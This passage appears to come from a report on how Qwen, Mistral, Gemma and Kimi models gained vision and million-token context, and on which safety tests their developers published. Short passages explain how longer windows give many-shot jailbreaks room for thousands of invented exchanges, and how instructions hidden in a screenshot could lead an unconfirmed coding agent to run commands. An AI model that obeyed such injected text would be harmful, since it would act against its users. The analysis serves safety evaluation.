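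By early 2025, Alibaba also knew of strong models built on Qwen. It chose InternVL2.5-78B as a main competitor for Qwen2.5-VL and used its scores as the previous record for open models on many of the tests, but didn't note in the comparison table that InternVL2.5-78B is built on Qwen's own text model. Alibaba also trained both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on PixMo, a public dataset in which people point at objects in pictures. The Allen Institute for AI had created PixMo for Molmo, a family of vision models whose largest member uses Qwen2 72B. This is direct evidence of influence on the official models' training data, but not on the decision to release a vision version.

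About two months after that report, Alibaba released the text-only Qwen3 weights. In June, Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, attached a vision encoder to the 8B model and published it as Keye-VL, which could hardly have surprised Alibaba. None of this shows that Alibaba tested how Qwen3 would respond to harmful requests once someone had added vision. The main comparisons for Qwen3-VL don't show it either, because the only competing vision models they include are closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

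### Qwen3.5 and later models

Alibaba made such retrofits unnecessary in February 2026 by releasing its first open-weight Qwen3.5 model, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement calls a "native vision-language model". Trackers cited by SemiAnalysis list the release date as either the 16th or the 17th. The model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.5* that a proprietary model released alongside it also accepts images. The open-weight family grew to eight vision-language models, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*.

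"Native" refers mainly to the training. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 learned from text, images and video mixed together, but the model still has a separate vision encoder. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal Qwen* (2026) describes its projector as similar to Qwen3-VL's, but without DeepStack's repeated additions of visual features. The Qwen3.6 models also accept images, and *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests them alongside Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a related model that also takes in and produces speech.

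With these models, outsiders no longer determine whether a new Qwen model can process images, so Alibaba is more clearly responsible for testing that ability. When it released Qwen3.5, Alibaba highlighted the model's results in language, coding, agent tasks, image and video comprehension, and operating graphical interfaces, but not in safety.

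## Qwen's long-context versions

Alibaba has handled context length differently from vision. Since releasing Qwen2 in June 2024, it has supplied a method that lets its open-weight language models process texts about four times as long as any in their training. Users of recent models turn it on themselves by editing a settings file.

| Models | Date | Window without the method | Window with it |
|---|---|---|---|
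| Qwen2, 7B and 72B | June 2024 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | September 2024 | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Qwen2.5-1M, 7B and 14B | January 2025 | 262,144 | about 1 million |
| Qwen3, updated versions | July 2025 | 262,144 | 1,010,000 |

### Dual chunk attention

The main part of the method is dual chunk attention, which An, Huang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Alibaba and Fudan University introduced in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024). It renumbers the tokens so that no two appear further apart than tokens did in training. It leaves RoPE's rotations unchanged, whereas position interpolation and YaRN slow them down.

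Take a model with a trained window of 10 tokens that has to read 18, numbered 0 to 17. The method cuts the text into three chunks of six. The keys in every chunk get the positions 0 to 5. A token's query position depends on which chunk the key is in:

- For keys in the same chunk, the six query positions are also 0 to 5.
- For keys in the chunk just before, they are 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The count carries on from the previous chunk and stops at 9, the highest position the model knows.
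- For keys in any earlier chunk, the query position is always 9.

The query position minus the key position gives the distance that RoPE encodes. For token 13, the second token of the third chunk, the results are:

| Earlier token | True distance | Query position | Key position | Distance the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (same chunk) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 (chunk before) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
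| 6 (chunk before) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 (first chunk) | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 (first chunk) | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With chunks of s tokens and a trained window of c tokens, let r = i mod s for the token at position i. Its query position is r when it attends to its own chunk, the smaller of s + r and c − 1 when it attends to the previous chunk, and c − 1 when it attends to any earlier chunk. The distance never exceeds c − 1.

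The drawback is that distances to faraway tokens become inaccurate. Token 5 now appears closer to token 13 than token 6 does, and in a longer text, tokens at the same place in two distant chunks would appear equally far away. Distances to nearby tokens stay exact, which in this example covers at least the four tokens before each token.

An and colleagues measured what each of the three rules contributes. With the first rule alone, perplexity stayed low because the next word depends mostly on the words just before it. However, the model could not retrieve a hidden number from another chunk. Adding the fixed position for all other chunks improved retrieval but made perplexity much worse, because it distorted the distances between neighbouring words on either side of a chunk boundary. With the special rule for adjacent chunks, both perplexity and retrieval were good.

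They tested the method on Meta's models. Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 7.87 at 4,096 tokens and 7.89 at 32,768. The best version with YaRN, also without further training, had a perplexity of 11.74 at 32,768 tokens. At 65,536 tokens, the 7-billion model's perplexity doubled to 15.87, while the 70-billion model's rose only from 5.24 to 5.59. The method also extended Together's 32,000-token version of Llama 2, a community retrofit, to 192,000 tokens.

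Researchers at Alibaba retrofitted another company's released weights, including the chat versions, a few months before Alibaba used the same method for Qwen2. The paper mentions "many potential" consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba lengthened the training texts from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens in a short stage near the end of pre-training and raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Dual chunk attention and YaRN's sharpening of attention then extend the context to 131,072 tokens without further training.

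The gain is large at lengths the models weren't trained on. On LV-Eval, whose questions require several pieces of evidence from a long text, the 72B chat model scored 31.8 at 128,000 tokens without the method and 48.8 with it. At 256,000 tokens, twice the advertised window, it scored 2.9 without the method and 42.4 with it. The model therefore remains fairly capable beyond its official limit when it uses the method.

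Alibaba used the same method for the open-weight Qwen2.5 models, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Only Qwen2.5-Turbo, which customers could use online but not download, was trained on longer texts and had a context window of a million tokens.

### Qwen2.5-1M

In January 2025, Alibaba released the weights of two chat models with a million-token window. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, describe how it made them from an unfinished version of the Qwen2.5 base models. Pre-training went through five lengths. The last column shows how the 14B model did after each stage on the longest texts in RULER, the set of retrieval tasks:

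| Length of training texts | RoPE base | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10,000 | not reported |
| 32,768 | 1,000,000 | 37.6 |
| 65,536 | 1,000,000 | 56.0 |
| 131,072 | 5,000,000 | 83.8 |
| 262,144 | 10,000,000 | 87.6 |

In the last three stages, three quarters of the training texts were full length and the rest were shorter. Scores on short texts fell only slightly, from 96.8 to 95.6 at 4,000 tokens. Alibaba does not say how many tokens it used, so the total can't be compared with the 800 billion Meta used for Llama 3.1.

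Ordinary long texts do little to teach a model to use distant context, because it can usually guess the next word from the last few sentences. Alibaba therefore added artificial tasks that require this skill. The model had to fill gaps, find paragraphs by keyword or position, and put shuffled paragraphs back in order.

The first stage of fine-tuning used examples of up to 32,768 tokens, and the second used a mixture of examples of up to 262,144. For the long examples, Qwen2.5 generated questions about extracts from long documents, and a system of search and reading tools answered them from the full text.

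The models rely on dual chunk attention and YaRN's sharpening to go from 262,144 tokens to a million. A copy of the 7B model's settings on Hugging Face has a chunk size of 262,144 tokens, so a million-token text falls into about four chunks. Alibaba also uses sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens and computes only those likely to matter. On eight Nvidia H20 processors, this and other optimisations cut the 14B model's wait before the first word of an answer from 12.2 minutes to 109 seconds for a million-token input.

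The table compares the new models with ordinary Qwen2.5 (with and without the extension method) and two competitors. LongBench-Chat measures how well answers about long texts match human preferences.

| Model | RULER, 128,000 tokens | LV-Eval, 256,000 tokens | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, without extension | 31.4 | 0.5 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with extension | 55.1 | 36.9 | 7.42 |
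| Qwen2.5-1M 7B | 84.4 | 42.7 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, without extension | 53.0 | 0.8 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B, with extension | 78.1 | 39.4 | 8.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1M 14B | 92.2 | 43.3 | 8.76 |
| Gradient's million-token Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 21.1 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.8 | not possible | 8.48 |

Extra training helps, and it helps the small model most. But above 256,000 tokens, all the published tests are searches for hidden items. In texts of up to a million tokens, the 14B model found a hidden number every time, and the 7B model made a few mistakes.

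In the report's more surprising result, the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B and 14B chat models, run with dual chunk attention, found a hidden number over 80% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, about 30 times the longest in their training. Alibaba published the software along with the result, so anyone who had already downloaded those models could use them on texts of that length, at least for simple searches.

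### Long-context versions from outsiders

The best-documented long-context version of Qwen from outside Alibaba is LongVA, the video model from June 2024. It had a context window of about 224,000 tokens, compared with 131,072 for Alibaba's Qwen2, and came out about seven months before Qwen2.5-1M. The longer window was meant to fit more video, though, so someone who needed to read a long text document, such as a contract, would probably not have considered it.

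Outsiders probably had less reason to extend Qwen's context window than Llama's, because Alibaba released the Qwen weights with its own method for longer windows of up to 131,072 tokens.

Yang and colleagues do not cite LongVA. They do name Gradient's Llama 3 among earlier attempts at a million-token context and tested their own models against it, so Alibaba knew what outsiders were doing to other companies' text models. Alibaba also took its formula for sharpening attention from Peng and colleagues, outsiders who had developed it on Meta's models. That work influenced the technique, but the report contains no sign that any community version prompted the release.

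### A longer window in the settings file

The July 2025 versions of Qwen3 accept 262,144 tokens by default. An edit to the model card of the largest reasoning version, titled *Add 1M support (#6)*, added instructions for extending this to 1 million tokens. The instructions are to download the model and "replace the content of your config.json with config_1m.json". The config.json file contains the settings the software uses to run the weights. The replacement settings turn on the extension method and sparse attention without changing the weights.

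The next step is to start a server with dual chunk attention and a maximum length of 1,010,000 tokens. GitCode's *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507*, a Chinese copy of the model card for the version without step-by-step reasoning, lists the same two steps. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also comes with these steps.

Hobbyists made this kind of change to LLaMA in 2023, but now the developer writes the settings file. The process has also become easier. Users of Qwen2.5-1M had to install Alibaba's own variant of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1M*, a hosting company's copy of the earlier model card. The Qwen3 instructions use a ready-made build. For Qwen3.5, which also takes 262,144 tokens by default, users turn on a "Long Context feature" that applies a YaRN setting from the model card, according to vLLM's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*.

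Memory is the main obstacle to running these models with a million tokens. The largest Qwen3 models need about 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and the 14B version of Qwen2.5-1M needs at least 320 gigabytes. Few private users have that much memory, but a company can rent it.

The choice of method matters for safety even on short inputs. Dual chunk attention gives a text that fits into one chunk the same positions as before, so the model's answers to short prompts don't change and earlier safety tests on those prompts still apply. YaRN with a fixed scaling factor changes the angles that encode position for every input. The effect on refusals may well be tiny, but earlier tests can't confirm that.

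### Which safety tests Alibaba published

Qwen2 is the high point of Alibaba's published safety testing for these text models. Yang and colleagues gave the 72B chat model prompts "prone to jail-breaking" in several languages and counted harmful answers. They compared it with GPT-4 and with Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B:

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen2 72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
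| Illegal behaviour | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.87% |
| Fraud | 2.41% | 3.40% | 8.49% |
| Pornography | 22.91% | 23.63% | 33.82% |
| Privacy | 2.47% | 3.37% | 15.03% |

The comparison with Mixtral is convincing, but the differences from GPT-4 are small, and without the number of prompts it is impossible to tell whether they are due to chance. The safety section does not name the languages, give the length of the inputs, or include false refusals. Its categories exclude weapons and cyberattacks, and Alibaba reports no rates for the smaller models.

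The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't repeat the test. Its closest substitute is an evaluation of the reward model, a separate network that scores answers during training. The reward model scored 92.7% on the safety part of one benchmark. But Alibaba found that such scores don't reliably predict how good the chat model trained with it will be, so the figure is weak evidence about Qwen2.5 itself.

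The Qwen2.5-1M report has no safety section, but one of its experiments is relevant to safety. Alibaba did the preference training for these models with examples of at most 8,192 tokens and found that it still improved their answers about long texts. The 7B model's score on LongBench-Chat rose from 7.32 to 8.08, and the 14B model's from 8.56 to 8.76. This suggests that good behaviour learned on short inputs carries over to longer ones, and it is the best argument that refusals do too.

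The argument has a gap because the benchmark measures the quality of answers, not refusals. The preference examples came from a stage of Qwen2.5's training that focused on mathematics, coding, logic and following instructions. Qwen2.5 then went through a second stage that rewarded harmlessness, among other things, but the account of Qwen2.5-1M does not mention this stage. If that account is complete, the million-token models learned to refuse mainly from their fine-tuning examples.

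Longer context windows also let an attacker fit more invented exchanges into a many-shot jailbreak. If each exchange takes 200 tokens, a window of 32,768 tokens holds about 160, one of 131,072 about 650, and one of 1,010,000 about 5,000. Meta's reported defence for Llama 3.1 covered 256 exchanges, while Alibaba describes no training against this attack for Qwen2.5-1M.

The Qwen3 instructions refer users to that same Qwen2.5-1M report for technical details of the million-token setting. The report gives retrieval scores and waiting times, but no violation rate. Alibaba clearly foresaw the longer window, since it wrote the settings file, and it tested whether the method works. A basic safety test would need little new material, because Alibaba could place its Qwen2 prompts at the end of long documents and compare the rates of harmful answers under the two settings files.

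## Mistral's Magistral and Devstral: vision removed, restored by users, then released

In May and June 2025, the French company Mistral AI released two open-weight models, Devstral and Magistral, that could not process images because Mistral had left out the vision encoder of the model they came from. Users copied the encoder from another Mistral download and attached it to the two models without further training. Mistral released its own versions with vision in September and December.

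The parent model, Mistral Small 3.1, has 24 billion parameters and came out on 17 March 2025. It added image input to January's Mistral Small 3 and extended the context window to 128,000 tokens (Willison, 2025, *Mistral Small 3.1*). Devstral Small, released in May, is for coding agents, which edit files and run commands until a programming task is done. Magistral Small, released in June, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers.

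### Mistral 7B, Pixtral and NeMo

Mistral's earlier models followed the more usual order. The first, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 and handled only text. That autumn, the open-source group Skunkworks AI combined it with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to make the vision model BakLLaVA, and Nous Research used YaRN to extend Mistral 7B's context window to 128,000 tokens.

Mistral released its counterparts in 2024. Mistral NeMo, from July, has a 128,000-token window, and Pixtral, from September, adds a vision encoder to NeMo. Both have 12 billion parameters, so neither was just an update of Mistral 7B. According to Mistral AI's *Model weights*, Mistral had earlier raised RoPE's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in version 0.2 of Mistral 7B and dropped the sliding window, which had limited each layer's attention to recent tokens.

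### Training on text alone

Mistral removed Devstral's vision encoder before fine-tuning. *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral made training examples by running an agent on software problems and checking the resulting code with automatic tests. Mistral fine-tuned the model on a broad selection of these runs, then on a more strictly filtered one. It then generated more runs and used reinforcement learning.

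Magistral Small went through a similar sequence. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral first fine-tuned the model on answers from a larger reasoning model, Magistral Medium, and included 10% general instructions to preserve its other abilities. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Mistral had trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone.

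In this method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. An answer earns 0.1 for the right format, another 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it keeps to the user's language. It can lose up to 0.1 for excessive length. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. For example, if one of four answers is correct and nothing else differs, the correct one scores 0.675 above the average and the others 0.225 below.

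This reward doesn't depend on images or on whether the model declines harmful requests. Mistral also left out a common penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, because it found that the model moved far away even with the penalty. The training could therefore have damaged the model's vision, which Mistral checked, and any refusals it had learned.

### What the image tests showed

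Mistral tested its text-trained reasoning models with the vision encoder attached, expecting that their scores on images might fall. Instead, several rose. MMMU-Pro is a harder edition of MMMU, the college-level test with pictures, and in its "vision" variant the question itself is part of the picture. The starting scores here come from subtracting the gains that Mistral reports:

| Test | Before text-only training | After |
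|---|---|---|
| MMMU | about 65% | 70% |
| MMMU-Pro, standard | 53.5% | 57.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, vision | about 40% | 52.1% |

The largest gains came on scientific questions that need a lot of reasoning in words. The model also applied its long written reasoning to pictures, although it was trained to reason this way only on text. Mistral reports no decline on "most" benchmarks and doesn't mention a gain on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures.

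The results are probably from Magistral Medium, whose weights Mistral did not release. The chart of scores doesn't name a model, but Medium produced the worked examples that accompany it. Magistral Small was trained differently, so the evidence that it kept its vision is indirect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists MiMo-VL alongside Magistral as a model whose image results improved after reasoning training on text.

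Alibaba also saw training on text alone change results on images in one stage of Qwen3-VL's training. Earlier safety test results on images may therefore no longer hold after such training. Mistral published no measurements of how its text-only training affected refusals.

### How users put the encoder back

A developer with the username ngxson attached Mistral Small's vision encoder to the May Devstral. According to the one-sentence description in ngxson's *Devstral Small with VISION support*, the result works "out-of-the-box" with llama.cpp, the program for running models on personal computers. A single command downloads and starts the model. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, also offered optional vision support for Devstral, as it notes in *Devstral*.

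Following ngxson's example, OptimusePrime added vision to Magistral. In *Magistral-Small-2506-Vision*, OptimusePrime describes grafting on Mistral Small 3.1's vision encoder without further training, and cites the image results in Mistral's paper as a sign that the reasoning would carry over. The published script loads three 24-billion-parameter models at once and needs about 150 GB of RAM, but no GPU. Neither model card is dated, but OptimusePrime credits ngxson, so ngxson's version came first. Both preceded Mistral's official Magistral with vision.

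Mistral updated Devstral in July 2025, again without vision. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, published a version with vision on 11 July, according to *Devstral-Vision-Small-2507* (2025), a page from the hosting company Featherless. Hartford explains there that he started with the complete Mistral Small 3.2, the successor to 3.1, and replaced its language weights with Devstral's. This was the opposite of OptimusePrime's approach. Hugging Face's *Devstral-Vision-Small-2507 GGUF*, the card for a compressed edition, calls Hartford's model the first Devstral with vision, although ngxson had probably already added vision to the May model.

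The first requirement for attaching an encoder like this is that the vectors have the right size. In Mistral Small 3.2, the encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each 14-by-14-pixel patch. A projector then merges every two-by-two group of patches and passes the result to a language model that uses 5,120 numbers per token, according to the dimensions in *mistral small 3.2 24B Instruct 2506 GGUF*. Fine-tuning on text doesn't change these sizes.

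The language model must also still be able to process the vectors. LLaVA's developers had to train a projector because their language model had never been trained with an image encoder. Mistral Small 3.1 had already been trained with the restored encoder, and the later training on text evidently did not erase its ability to use it. Meta had relied on the same principle when it swapped the language weights under its Llama 3 vision adapter.

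Mistral's paper offers a possible reason why so much of the earlier image understanding survived. The researchers mapped how reinforcement learning changed the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Magistral model and found one main direction along which both answer length and reward increased. The training may have mostly taught the model to reason for longer and changed little about how it represents what it reads. This is only a suggestion, because the map covers two of the billions of possible directions and the researchers did not measure image understanding along either.

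Other users did the reverse, removing the vision encoder from Mistral Small, which shows how separate it is from the rest of the model. casperhansen's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503 (TEXT ONLY)* gives an MMLU score of 77.25% without the encoder and 77.34% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. anthracite-core's *Modified Small 3.2* is a similar text-only version of Mistral Small 3.2.

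It is less clear how well the restored models read images. OptimusePrime checked that the model ran in vLLM but warned of possible configuration errors. Hartford promises "reliable screenshot analysis" without giving a score, and notes that nobody had trained the model to turn pictures into code. He says the model "inherits" Devstral's score of 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

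Hartford's text model also differs slightly from Devstral because he kept Mistral Small 3.2's token embeddings, the table that converts each token into a vector. It may therefore answer text requests slightly differently from the official model. OptimusePrime's version has no such change and should behave exactly like Magistral Small on text.

These versions had few users. Hugging Face showed 166 downloads in a month for ngxson's version and 27 for OptimusePrime's, compared with 5,968 for the official May Devstral and 40,919 for Magistral Small 1.0, though the counts may come from different months.

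### Why Mistral removed the encoder

Mistral AI wrote in the *Devstral Small 1.0* card, "As a coding agent, Devstral is text-only", which suggests that it removed vision because it did not think a programming model needed images. Saving memory can't have been a major reason, because the vision components in Hartford's version have 439 million parameters, less than 2% of the total.

Mistral appears to have given no reason for removing Magistral's vision encoder. The *Magistral Small 1.0* model card does not mention vision, although it links to the paper with the image results. OptimusePrime guessed that Mistral removed the encoder because the model did less well with images than with text. This is plausible, since Magistral Medium's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, far more than any of the image scores, but Mistral has not confirmed it.

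Mistral is unlikely to have removed the vision encoder from Magistral and Devstral for safety reasons. Both models derive from Mistral Small 3.1, which remained available with the same encoder under a licence that allows almost any use.

### The official versions

Mistral released Magistral Small 1.2, its first open-weight Magistral with vision, on 18 September 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2* (2025). Willison noted that Mistral described the release as one of two "minor updates". In December, Mistral released Devstral Small 2, which also accepts images and has a context window of 256,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 2 24B Instruct 2512*.

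| Date | Model | Made by | Reads images |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | yes |
| May 2025 | Devstral Small 1.0 | Mistral | no |
| between May and September 2025 | Devstral with vision | ngxson | yes |
| June 2025 | Magistral Small 1.0 | Mistral | no |
| between June and September 2025 | Magistral with vision | OptimusePrime | yes |
| July 2025 | Devstral Small 1.1 | Mistral | no |
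| July 2025 | Devstral 1.1 with vision | Hartford | yes |
| September 2025 | Magistral Small 1.2 | Mistral | yes |
| December 2025 | Devstral Small 2 | Mistral | yes |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | yes |

Magistral Small 1.2 may have a similar architecture to OptimusePrime's version. Both have a language model of about 24 billion parameters and a vision encoder. The official model starts from Mistral Small 3.2 instead of 3.1 and went through new reasoning training. Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2* card summarizes that training in exactly the same words used for the text-only version, without mentioning images. Mistral may therefore have trained on text again and kept the encoder this time, which would be close to what the users had done.

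The official version's clearest advantage is better reasoning. It scores 86.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 70.5% for the text-only version 1.1. All four tests in the model card's results table use only text, so the table doesn't show how much better the official model is with images.

Mistral also raised its recommended context length for Magistral Small, from 40,000 tokens in version 1.0 to the full 128,000 in version 1.2. It had recommended the lower limit because the model might do worse on longer inputs. It says version 1.2 should still give good results past 40,000 tokens, although performance "might degrade".

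In one of the card's examples, the user asks the model where a photograph was taken. The photograph shows a copy of the Eiffel Tower among Chinese apartment blocks, and the model answers Shenzhen. According to the image's file name, the place is Tianducheng, in Hangzhou, about 1,000 kilometres from Shenzhen. The mistake is harmless, but locating photographs is a privacy risk, and Mistral presents it simply as something to try.

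Mistral released the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2 alongside Devstral Small 2, but without vision. A user on Hugging Face later pointed out that Devstral 2's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, describes it as having vision, although the download contains no vision encoder. The encoder from the 24-billion-parameter models would probably not work with the larger model without a newly trained projector, because larger models generally use longer vectors.

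On 16 March 2026, Mistral combined its separate lines for reasoning, vision and coding agents in Mistral Small 4. The model accepts images and has a context window of 256,000 tokens. Only four of its 128 expert sub-networks process each token, so it uses about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026).

Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0* (2025) gives 30 November 2025 as the retirement date for that version. Mistral deprecated version 1.2 on 30 April 2026 and names Small 4 as its replacement. Many people who had already downloaded the older models could not switch, because those models run on a single consumer graphics card when compressed, while Mistral's stated minimum for Small 4 is several data-centre processors. The user-made versions could therefore remain useful long after Mistral released the replacement.

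### Safety information

Mistral has been unusually open about how little safety training its open-weight models receive. Its documentation says the models are "not tuned for safety" because Mistral wants users to develop moderation suited to their own purposes. The statement covers the text-only Magistral and Devstral, as well as NeMo and Pixtral. Alibaba had already found high rates of harmful answers from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which is consistent with the statement.

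Adding vision may therefore put fewer refusals at risk in Magistral and Devstral than in Llama 3, where it could weaken refusals that Meta had trained and tested. A model "not tuned for safety" can still refuse some requests, though, and Mistral's documents don't show how often these models do.

The Magistral and Devstral papers report no safety tests, and neither do the cards for the first text-only version of each model. The parts of the Magistral Small 1.2 card that list its features, results and recommended settings don't mention safety either. In its Small 4 announcement, Mistral gives no safety results and refers customers to its "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation.

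The users' cards add little safety information, and those by ngxson and OptimusePrime have none. Hartford's has a short ethics section, where he advises people to check generated code for security flaws, verify the model's reading of images, watch for bias and take "appropriate safety measures". He reports no tests of whether the combined model refuses harmful requests or obeys instructions hidden in a screenshot.

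Hidden instructions are a particular danger for Devstral because it can act on a user's computer. Mistral recommends running the agent with OpenHands, and its example set-up turns off user confirmation of actions and selects no security analyser. These settings may be the usual defaults, and OpenHands runs the agent in an isolated environment. But Hartford recommends the same software for a model that reads screenshots, so a misleading image could lead the model directly to run a command.

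On 4 August 2026, Mistral announced Shieldstral, an open-weight safety filter with 3 billion parameters. Developers describe in ordinary language what the filter should look for, then give it text or an image to check. SiliconANGLE reported that it scored an average of 83.8% on image-safety benchmarks, better than every model it was compared with. As with Llama Guard 3 Vision, the score measures only the filter's performance.

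### What Mistral had anticipated

Before or around the release of Magistral Small, Mistral had tested a text-trained reasoning model with its original vision encoder attached, much like the one OptimusePrime would assemble. Mistral had therefore tested this kind of retrofit, at least on the larger Magistral, but it had measured only ability. It could have used the same set-up to measure how the model answered harmful requests that included pictures.

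Mistral also expressed a vague interest in vision at the end of the Magistral paper, which mentions "integrated multimodality" among the things it hoped to pursue. Neither paper discusses whether users might reattach the encoder. Unsloth, one of the groups that restored vision, says it worked with Mistral to find and fix bugs in Devstral, but this doesn't show that they discussed restoring vision.

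Nothing in Mistral's documents indicates that the users' versions prompted the official ones. Three months before Mistral released Magistral with its vision encoder, the paper's image results had already given the company a reason to do so.

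## Gemma 3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4

Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have each added vision to a line of open-weight models that began as text-only. Outside developers had already done this for Google's Gemma and for DeepSeek V4 Flash. No outside vision version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 is known, so its successor, Kimi K2.5, serves as a comparison. The three lines range from 1 billion to about 1.6 trillion parameters, which is wide enough to check whether outside developers add vision first only when a model is small.

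### Outside versions of Gemma, and PaliGemma

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In late March, researchers at Intel published LLaVA-Gemma, which applied the LLaVA recipe to both sizes. Google's own version, PaliGemma, followed on 14 May. Google combined the 2B text model with a SigLIP encoder and trained all the parts together. It intended PaliGemma to be fine-tuned for particular tasks, so the model was not a substitute for a chat model that accepts images.

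Gemma 2, which came out in June 2024, also had an outside vision version before an official one. A team at Alibaba released Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B, a vision version of the 9B model, in September, and Google released PaliGemma 2 in December. The outside versions probably didn't influence Google, which had been building vision models of the same design, under the name PaLI, since before Gemma existed.

Outsiders also tried to lengthen the context window. In May 2024, a small group published gemma-2B-10M, a version of the smallest Gemma with a claimed window of 10 million tokens. They trained it only briefly, and it was more of a demonstration than a usable model.

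### How Google built Gemma 3

Google added vision and long context to its main open-weight models with Gemma 3 in March 2025. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B, 12B and 27B models accept images and up to 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as Gemma 2. The 1B model handles only text and has a window of 32,000 tokens, so outside developers could still add vision or a longer context to it.

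The three larger Gemma 3 models share one SigLIP encoder, which Google trained on visual assistant tasks and then froze. The encoder scales every image to 896 by 896 pixels and averages the resulting vectors in blocks of four by four, leaving 256 vectors per image. Because the encoder was frozen, Google could compute the vectors for all training images in advance. Google pre-trained the language models on a mixture of text and images.

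Gemma 3 resizes every picture to a square, which makes small print in a long document illegible. Google's Pan and Scan method addresses this by cutting such pictures into several crops at inference time and encoding each one separately. It needs no training, and it raised the 27B model's score on questions about infographics from 59.4% to 76.4%.

To give Gemma 3 a longer context window, Google trained it on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then applied position interpolation at the end of pre-training, citing Chen and colleagues at Meta. It compressed positions eightfold, although the window grew only fourfold, because that worked best in practice. One layer in six attends to the whole text and the rest attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, which greatly reduces the memory needed for long inputs. Google found that the models worked well up to 128,000 tokens but got worse rapidly beyond that,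 so a longer window would probably require training the model again.

### Safety tests for Gemma 3

Google wrote that it had evaluated the new ability to answer questions about images, but it published few details. It measured the violation rate by giving the models many machine-written adversarial prompts and having people judge the answers. It described the rate as "significantly low overall" but didn't give a figure or say whether any of the prompts included images. For PaliGemma, Google had at least published figures on how often the model wrote toxic captions for photographs of people.

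Google also tested Gemma 3's knowledge relevant to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with multiple-choice questions, and used a set from outside researchers for chemical hazards. It rated the model's knowledge as low, again without giving scores. Such questions measure what a model can recall, and Google reported no uplift study with images.

Google had tested earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks. For Gemma 3, it chose a "streamlined" set of evaluations, even though the model line was gaining vision and long context. It argued that a thorough test of a more capable model usually covers a weaker one too, and that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger open models were already available. Both arguments, like Meta's about Muse Glimmer, concern capabilities but not refusals. Google reported no safety test with long inputs.

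With Gemma 3, Google built ShieldGemma 2, a separate 4B filter that checks images for violence, sexual content and dangerous material.

Google had clearly planned to add vision, since it presented PaliGemma at the event where it announced Gemma 2. In the Gemma 3 report, Google stressed that releasing weights is irreversible and that developers need to understand how people use models "in the wild", but it did not discuss outsiders adding abilities to its models. Gemma 4 also accepts images, and outsiders have since attached its encoder to a much larger Chinese model.

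### Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a text-only model, in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. People who wanted to use it with images could have another model describe them first. In *Look, Recite, Then Answer* (2025), for example, Kimi K2 answers questions about images after a separate model puts the visual information into words. This workaround needs no training, which may be one reason why no true vision version from outsiders is known, though an obscure one may exist.

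Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. According to a summary of *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot built it by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot had used roughly the same number to train the original. The vision encoder, MoonViT-3D, has only about 425 million parameters, and a small projector connects it to the language model.

Developers who add vision to a trained text model usually do so late and use a high proportion of images. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot reports that mixing in 10 to 20% from an early stage worked better for both images and text than adding a high proportion near the end, with the same total number of tokens. Adding many images late seems to disrupt what the model has already learned about language. Community retrofits necessarily come late, which is a reason to expect them to be worse, at least when they retrain the language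 model.

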